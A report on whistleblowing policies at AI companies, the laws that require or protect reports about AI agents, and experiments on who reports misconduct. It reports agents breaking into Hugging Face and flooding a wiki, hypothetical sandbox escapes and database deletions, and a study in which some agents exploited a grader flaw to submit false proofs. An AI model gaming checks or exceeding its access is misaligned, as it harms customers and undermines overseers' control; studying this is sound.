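Anthropic published a policy for staff reports in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns, called it the first that a leading AI company had published without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. But AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that it covered only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published.

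Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, though AIWI thought research partners and organisations that evaluate models could probably use the channel too. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that role at the time, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president.

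Anthropic has since revised the policy, releasing the new version internally in February 2026, when it rewrote the RSP, and publicly on 24 March. Anthropic (2026) says the changes add reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. An informal question suits someone who has seen something odd and might otherwise wait until they were sure it broke a rule.

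Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the main promises. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any problems it confirms. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. The policy sets no number of days for "promptly". Anthropic's change log lists no changes to these promises in the four revisions since the February rewrite.

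Including unconfirmed reports in the quarterly update is a good idea, because a board that saw only confirmed ones couldn't tell a quarter with no complaints from one in which Anthropic dismissed every complaint.

The weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is about catastrophic risk, so an agent that leaks a customer's file has probably not put Anthropic in breach of it. On its transparency hub, last updated on 23 July, Anthropic (2026) lists three main channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for RSP violations. Someone who saw an agent break an ordinary rule would presumably use the forum. Anthropic mentions confidentiality protections for all three channels but describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

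OpenAI invites reports about almost any model behaviour but promises only to review them, while Anthropic promises to investigate a much smaller set of reports. This may be partly because a possible breach of a written rule is easier to investigate than a general worry. For everyday misbehaviour by agents, OpenAI's invitation is more useful, but it would be better paired with Anthropic's procedure.

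Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on public speech by promising not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

Anthropic has also changed which staff see the full text of its Risk Reports. It regularly publishes these reports on its models with some passages removed, and says staff who have the full text can speak up if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full text. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The smaller group may be a weaker safeguard, depending partly on who chooses its members.

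### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest outside review of OpenAI's policy so far, though AIWI describes the review as preliminary. AIWI had studied the 2024 version with a group of experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the new version wholly or partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the count doesn't show how much effect they had.

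OpenAI's 2024 policy was three pages long and began its instructions with a duty to report misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). AIWI found it unclear which reports would lead to an independent investigation. It also objected that the legal team, whose job is to protect the company, controlled the process. The 2026 version is 13 pages long, gives Compliance a central role and has a separate category for safety concerns. AIWI considers it the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company.

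AIWI also praises the new deadlines for acknowledgements and updates but does not mention that OpenAI states them only for reports of misconduct. Someone relying on AIWI's summary might expect an answer within two days about a misbehaving agent, but OpenAI has not promised one.

Most of the gaps AIWI names concern what happens when the company and the reporter disagree. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, human resources and senior executives. It offers reporters no appeal and no way to take a concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside the appendix for the European Union, it does not promise to obtain consent before revealing a reporter's identity. It also does not make clear whether staff could enforce its ban on retaliation where no statute protects them, or say how it will measure whether the system works. AIWI also finds that the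 policy lacks several commitments that California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter, but acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

The lack of an appeal is probably the most serious gap for reports about agents. If Compliance decides that the right people have considered the matter and an engineer then sees the agent repeat the behavior, the engineer can file another report, but it goes back to Compliance. OpenAI allows staff to contact an outside authority at any time without telling the company, but that is a large step for a problem as small as a stray file, and it may not be obvious which authority would be interested.

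AIWI advises insiders to consult a lawyer before escalating high-stakes concerns, noting that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That figure makes internal reporting sound riskier than it is. AIWI also reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their employer first, so people who report internally would make up most of the retaliation cases even if the internal route were no riskier. The advice is sensible for someone who wants to accuse an executive, but it would be excessive for a support engineer who only has a file name and a version number to report.

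The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire covers more companies but relies on self-reporting. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the whistleblowing questions, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined. The answers predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies. All four companies claimed that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. AIWI later found OpenAI's policy ambiguous about whether its staff have this independence.

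The checkbox answers could also make a policy look broader than the company's own description of it. The institute asked whether each company's policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its added note mentioned only government agencies. Two companies admitted that they had no deadlines for handling reports. Another claimed the most demanding option, which was acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, an outcome within 90, and a right to escalate inside and outside the company if it missed those deadlines.

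A reporting channel also needs a recipient with some authority. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies had written down at the time, so some may have had risk officers or internal auditors without mentioning them.

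### What the other companies publish

The journalist Rocket Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could push other companies to follow. At the time, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their whistleblowing policies. Google has a public code of conduct, which Google DeepMind cited in its questionnaire answers along with several internal policies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their whistleblowing policies. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

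In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven developers. They found explicit provisions on escalation and whistleblowing at Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI, and vague ones at Magic and Microsoft. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA did not mention the subject. Some of these companies may well have internal rules, as Google DeepMind's questionnaire answers indicate, but a prospective employee cannot learn from their frameworks how they would treat a report.

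xAI's position depends on which document one reads. In the questionnaire it ticked only violations of laws and regulations as a subject its whistleblowing policy covers, and said the policy was not public. In its safety framework, it also allows employees to report anonymously when the company does not follow that framework. For an agent that misbehaves without breaking a law or the framework, neither document offers a clear route.

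### After the summer of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made or announced two changes, neither of which amended its rules for staff reports. In one, it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Under the January policy, Compliance is supposed to review safety concerns with subject-matter experts. If those experts now work in the groups that build or run the agents, Compliance will find it harder to get a disinterested opinion.

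The other change concerns disclosure to the public. In early September outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned model behaviour. Such a framework could also help staff, because an employee who thinks her company should disclose an incident has a stronger case if she can point to a published rule.

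### The published terms compared

Entries marked "questionnaire" come from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company and policy | Subjects invited | Who may report | Anonymity | Recipient | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | All personnel; contractors often to their own employer first | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, security investigators or Integrity Line | Acknowledgement within 2 business days (a target); update within 30 days | None stated |
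| OpenAI, AI safety | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, including unsafe model behaviour | All personnel | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Normal business channels preferred; Compliance or Integrity Line at any time | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, RSP noncompliance | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff; apparently some research partners | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer; a board member if the report is about the officer | "Promptly"; the RSP gives no number of days | None in the RSP |
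| Google DeepMind | Breaches of law or its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety, misleading claims about AI (questionnaire) | Employees; terms for others unclear | Yes, with technical protection (questionnaire) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Breaches of law (questionnaire); failure to follow its safety framework | Employees; terms for others unclear | Yes, but with no technical protection specified (questionnaire) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
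| Meta | No published policy as of January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

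## Which reports the law requires or protects

A company can change its reporting policy at any time, and a reporter it has punished may be unable to enforce the old one. California, New York and the European Union have now written some of the promises found in such policies into law. Some of their rules require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, whether or not anyone has complained. Others forbid companies to punish people for making certain reports. Legislators wrote most of these rules for AI, but the rules mainly bind the companies that build the largest models, and they often won't cover a firm that runs an agent on another company's model.

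### Incidents a company must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

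Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. Either someone dies or is injured because an outsider obtained a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the developer lost control of the model, or a "catastrophic risk" results in actual harm. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, even if no one has been harmed, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

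SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

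In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report an incident.

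New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen say it closely resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed safety plans and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law or code | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
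| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European reporting duty starts at much lower levels of harm than California's. California also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may review the others.

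### Models used only inside the company

In California, most of these duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it releases the model, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries. The main exception is the transparency report, which developers must publish only when they release a new model.

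The claim is more plausible in Europe. Kodama and Chen describe the AI Act's safety rules as binding companies whose models are deployed in the EU. The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model when it is used only in internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A coding agent that writes software for sale might not meet these conditions, in which case the rules would cover it. An experimental agent still in training would more likely be exempt, and staff who saw it misbehave might then have no European incident rule to cite.

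### Who may report without being punished

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes an engineer at the same company who uses the agent every day but has no safety duties, and it seems to exclude a contractor who grades the agent's transcripts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

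SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer broke the law's rules on transparency and incident reporting. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

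For everyday misbehaviour by agents, the second ground is probably more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. An employee who reports this doesn't have to show that 50 lives were at risk. She doesn't have to work on safety either, because California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. But this protection depends on what the developer chose to promise, and staff can safely report less if the framework is vague, because a vague framework is hard to break.

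If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This requirement would help her if an agent's owner punished her and called it performance management. She can also ask for a temporary court order. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would scare other covered employees out of reporting.

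In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Kodama and Chen write that this protection starts in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and colleagues who help a reporter. Most employers with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. A reporter may also go straight to an authority, and the AI Office has an online tool for this.

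The Directive protects only reports of actual or likely breaches of a rule. The Code of Practice partly covers reports of other risks, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. They count negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as retaliation.

Most American states protect only reports of law-breaking, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as an exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects someone who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section sets no minimum number of victims, so it may be more useful to a person in New York than the RAISE Act.

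### Telling only the company

Staff usually report to somebody at work first. SB 53 supports this by requiring large developers to provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, but a reporter who learns from the updates that nothing has been done can try elsewhere. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This prevents the owner of a misbehaving agent from keeping such reports to himself.

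An older federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, can leave people who report only internally with less protection. This financial reform offers whistleblowers double back pay and several years to sue, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), a company that owns data centres had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act did not protect him because he had not told the SEC. If he had, the act would have protected him even if the company had dismissed him only for the internal report.

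The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports at listed companies, though it gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may cover staff of listed companies with AI products if their reports concern securities fraud, fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. An employee might well be covered for reporting that the company told investors a person approves every step its agents take when it knew this was false, but almost certainly not for reporting a stray file.

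The ruling gives someone who suspects securities fraud a reason to contact the SEC before, or at the same time as, her own manager. This incentive is awkward when the report concerns an AI agent, because the manager may be able to stop the agent within the hour and the SEC can't.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced that May with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues, would avoid the Digital Realty problem by protecting internal reports as well as reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays people for work, so it would also apply to firms that use agents but don't develop them. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as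 word processors, which could cause arguments because companies increasingly sell agents as part of office software.

The bill would protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who wins her case would get her job back, double back pay and damages, and no contract could take these rights away. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover fears of highly speculative harms.

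In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali and colleagues). In late September Grassley tried to pass his whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them. His bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

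Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove some of the state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the federal duties replacing them would include publishing plans for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and accepting outside review.

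Whistleblowing is not among those three subjects, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might remain in force. But the ban would be much less useful in practice without the state transparency rules, because staff could no longer rely on a breach of those rules and would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

Trahan has since been reworking the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds, citing Politico, that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models. That would bring one important internal use of agents under federal reporting rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

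### Three cases

Suppose first that **an agent deletes a customer's database**. If the company that runs the agent doesn't train frontier models, SB 53 doesn't apply. Only the general statute protects its staff in California, and it requires a reasonable belief that somebody broke a law. A careless deletion may only breach a contract. Staff at a frontier developer are hardly better off, because the damage is probably far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. In New York, a reporter would need to point to a danger to public health or safety, which is easier if the database held hospital records rather than sales leads.

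European staff are more likely to be protected. If the database held personal data, losing it counts as a data breach under EU privacy law, and the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of violations of that law. An employee or contractor who reports that the company is hiding the loss is then protected, whether she uses the company's channel or goes to a national authority.

If an agent leaves its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, but harms no one, the escape is not a reportable loss of control in California. It could still be a critical safety incident if the agent deceived its developer, but simply finding an open network connection is not deception. A member of the safety team may be protected for reporting the escape, since she can report a risk before it causes harm. She would need reasonable cause to believe that such escapes could lead to a catastrophe, and she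 could tell her supervisor, a covered colleague with power to act, the Attorney General or a federal authority. To be protected, a support engineer with the same evidence would have to show that the escape involved a breach of law, which might include a breach of the company's own framework.

A New York employee could tell a supervisor or a public body if she reasonably believed the escape showed a substantial and specific danger to the public. In Europe, signatories of the Code have promised not to punish staff who tell the authorities about a systemic risk, and the Code lists loss of control as one. The Directive would protect staff only if the escape involved a breach of EU rules, which is doubtful if the company had not released the model.

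The federal bill might not protect the first person to report that an agent has escaped its sandbox. It protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, and the company has not yet had a chance to respond when she makes her report. She could still claim protection by arguing that the hole in the sandbox was also a security lapse that might let someone steal the model. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

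In the last case, **a manager orders staff to stop logging such events**. An employee who reports this is accusing a person, and the laws generally cover such reports better. If a large developer has promised in its published framework to record escapes, the order makes the company break SB 53, and any employee in California may report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. If the company used its logs to assure investors that its agents were safe, Sarbanes-Oxley might also apply, as might Dodd-Frank if the employee told the SEC. The federal bill would probably cover the order if the events showed a substantial and specific danger.

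But an order to stop recording near misses may also be legal. Signatories of the European code have to document serious incidents, and a harmless escape or a small deletion may not count as serious. If the California framework doesn't mention logs either, a manager can give the order without clearly breaking any of these rules, and an employee who objects may be unprotected outside New York.

### What high thresholds do to early reports

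Early reports are usually about small things, such as a stray file or a harmless escape. They are valuable because the same fault may do more harm later, but the person reporting it can seldom show how much more. SB 53's thresholds therefore protect her least when her report could prevent the most harm. The law also requires the damage to arise from a single incident, which makes the thresholds harder to meet. For example, if a fault in one model caused agents to wipe data at 200 companies over a month, at a cost of $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if a court counted each deletion separately, each incident would fall far below the threshold.

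The California Legislature explains in its findings why it concentrated on the largest developers. It wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and to have developers take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It does not explain why it set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 people or $1 billion. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

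Bullock and Arnold argue that if a whistleblower law is too broad, disgruntled employees could hand a company's technical secrets to competitors with impunity. They think the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" standard strikes a sensible balance, and Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The concern about secrets barely applies when an employee reports to her own supervisor, who is normally entitled to know them, so a law could set a lower threshold for internal reports than for external ones.

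A high threshold is easier to defend for the reports companies must make to the state than for the employee reports the law protects. If every developer reported every stray file, the Office of Emergency Services would struggle to find the serious cases. Protecting an employee who tells her manager about a stray file adds nothing to the state's workload unless the company retaliates.

From 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. A low number of reports will be weak evidence that agents are behaving well, because the count leaves out staff without safety duties and covered employees have little legal reason to report small faults.

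## Experiments on who reports and when

An experiment can help estimate how many people saw something and kept quiet. Researchers change one thing for some participants, such as how well the procedure protects them. If those participants report more, some of the others probably kept quiet. The best experiments of this kind concern harassment and fraud by people, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. In 2026 researchers also published experiments in which AI agents do the reporting.

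### Noise that protects the reporter

Suppose a company asks its engineers, "In the past month, did you see an agent break a rule?" Some will hesitate to answer "yes" because they think the agent's owner might find out. With garbling, the survey software records every "yes" correctly but also records a random 20% of the "no" answers as "yes". If 28% of the records are "yes", the company can calculate the share of engineers who really gave that answer:

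(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 10%

Of 100 engineers, 10 answered "yes", and the software changed 18 of the other 90 answers to "yes". If an owner obtains the records and sees a "yes" beside someone's name, there is only a 36% chance (10 in 28) that the person gave that answer.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried this at a Bangladeshi garment maker with more than 25,000 workers. Their paper, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, builds on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory of intimidation. Interviewers phoned workers from two of the company's plants outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them, 63% of those they tried to recruit. The researchers dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure, and one more because the worker was under 18. The remaining 2,143 workers were 81% women, and their managers were nearly all men.

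The interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned about half the workers to direct questions and the rest to garbled ones, in which 20% of "no" answers were switched to "yes". Some workers in each group had a friendly chat with the interviewer before the sensitive questions, and some did not have to name their team or supervisor.

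| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it in the control group | Increase from garbling | Teams with at least one report, with garbling | Chance of a second report in such a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 72% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 40% | 8% |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Neither the chat nor leaving out the team's name had a clear effect on its own, though some evidence suggested that they helped when combined with garbling. Garbling raised reports of threats by 12 points among men but only 3 among women.

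An older way to add noise is to have people roll a die in private and answer "yes", whatever the truth, if it lands on a one or a two. But frightened people ignore the die and answer "no", and if enough do this, a "yes" is incriminating again. Garbling avoids this because the software adds the noise even if every worker answers "no".

The noise itself may not have persuaded people. The interviewers also told workers in the garbled group that the system made it safe to report an issue, and that might have been enough. To check this, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The garbled group was no more likely than other workers to answer "yes", so workers seem to have understood that the protection had ended. The researchers concede that this doesn't settle the matter, and suggest a trial that uses the same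 reassuring words but guarantees only one "yes" in a hundred.

### What garbling can do for reports about agents

Garbling does not suit a report of a single event. The support engineer who found the stray file has to name the package and the version, and no software can add believable noise to those details. Unless the software invented faults in other releases, which investigators would waste days on, everyone would know that her report was genuine.

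Garbling could, however, help a company estimate how much its staff leave unreported. Suppose 200 engineers answer the question about agents that break rules, and the company estimates from the garbled records that 20 of them saw this happen. If only four people filed reports that month, about one in five of those who saw something reported it. A manager needs roughly this number to judge how strongly an empty queue suggests that no agent broke the rules.

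By Boudreau and colleagues' formulas, switching each "no" independently could easily put the 10% estimate off by 7 percentage points in either direction. The company can reduce this error to about 2 points by choosing exactly 40 of the 200 people in advance and recording their answers as "yes". The researchers did something similar with two in every ten people. Fixing the number protects people less if the records leak, however, because the amount of noise in them is known.

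A noisy report justifies only a mild response. Boudreau and colleagues suggest sending the manager to a training seminar or reviewing his work more thoroughly, and they rule out dismissing him. With AI agents, the safety team can read more logs from the teams whose records contain the most "yes" answers. This response is mild but also informative, and the safety team doesn't need to know who complained.

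According to the team figures in the table, when one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another did was only 8%, so a company that waited for a second report would have ignored most such teams. But the survey covered only about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 people, so there may have been other victims who weren't interviewed. The finding is more relevant to owners who mistreat staff than to faults that agents share.

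It is hard to tell from the experiment how staff at an AI company would behave, because the workers answered a question from someone who phoned them, whereas the support engineer has to start the report herself. That difference seems to matter. Among workers who told interviewers about threats when asked directly, only 43% had used one of the factory's own channels, compared with 68% for sexual harassment. A company that regularly asks its staff may therefore learn about problems that nobody reports to its hotline.

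The other feature is that no supervisor faced consequences for a worker's answer, and senior managers received only totals. Ambitious workers might make false reports if doing so could get a supervisor fired, and the garbling would make false reports harder to detect. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of false reporting when they compared workers who had enough schooling for promotion with those who did not, but workers had little to gain from lying in this survey. They recommend adding noise until people are willing to complain and only then increasing the consequences, but they have tested only the first step.

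People often have good reasons to be careful about reporting. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, a site on development economics, cites evidence that people who report violence by a co-worker suffer large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years. The violence itself may account for part of those losses.

### Protection and rewards

Better protection can also increase false reports. Critics of whistleblower laws worry that poor performers will accuse their managers to avoid dismissal. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection*. When protection was easy to get because it depended on employees' beliefs rather than the facts, employees made more truthful reports and more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protecting only reports supported by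 the facts reduced these problems.

Most reporting policies for AI protect anyone who reports in good faith, which is closer to the easy version. The experiment is a reason to worry about this when the report concerns a person. If an engineer claims that her manager told her in private to stop logging an agent's escapes, investigators may have no evidence beyond their two accounts. A false report about an agent does less harm, since the log can usually refute it. A company could therefore protect good-faith reports about agents generously with little risk. Applying the strict version to these reports would be a mistake, because someone who notices odd behaviour early often can't prove anything.

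Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied money and reputation in another laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Participants could report law-breaking that benefited their firm and harmed the public. Financial rewards made them more likely to report and did little to displace their other motives. The prospect of public judgement increased reporting when the public was well aware of the harm, and reduced it when the public was less aware.

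The result on public judgement is probably more useful here, because the harm an agent does is often hard to see. Colleagues who read in the team's chat that a package contains an extra file may think the reporter is being fussy, but they would judge her differently if they knew the file held customers' addresses. A company that praises reporters in public should therefore also explain what could have gone wrong. The result on rewards is harder to apply to agents, because someone paid per report has a reason to report every oddity she sees, and an agent can produce many.

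Laboratory experiments are good at isolating a cause but much worse at showing how large its effect would be in a real workplace, because participants risk small sums and don't have to face the person they accused at work afterwards. The participants also knew what had happened, as did the workers in Bangladesh. People who supervise agents often don't know what the agents did, and that problem is easier to see in a study where the potential reporters were AI agents.

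### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* in September 2026. They had set out to learn how a large group of agents collaborates, not whether it would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating, under threat of zero credit for any agent that tried it. Once the grader accepted an agent's proof, that problem was closed to the others.

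The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader and submitted a false proof, which the system added to the library. Other agents copied the method, and 27 minutes later the remaining 34 problems were closed too.

tbreak, a technology site, gives the researchers' breakdown. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5% started honestly but later joined in. The objectors made up 24%, and the other 62% never noticed the cheating and went on working on problems until there were none left. Objectors therefore outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. Of the 38 agents that noticed, nearly two thirds objected. Paglieri told Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* that after one agent complained publicly, others joined in as fast as the cheating had spread.

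The objectors checked the false proofs, warned other agents and boycotted the task. When this failed, they reported the cheating to the organisers through the platform's bug-report tool, as Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* describes. Nobody read those reports during the run. The agents also had no way to remove false proofs from the library or to penalise the cheats. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

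That judgement seems right about the reporting channel. The agents used the form to reach people, though it was meant for something else, and the organisers learned of this only afterwards. Companies with human staff can make the same mistake if they treat the bug queue as a technical matter that can wait until next week.

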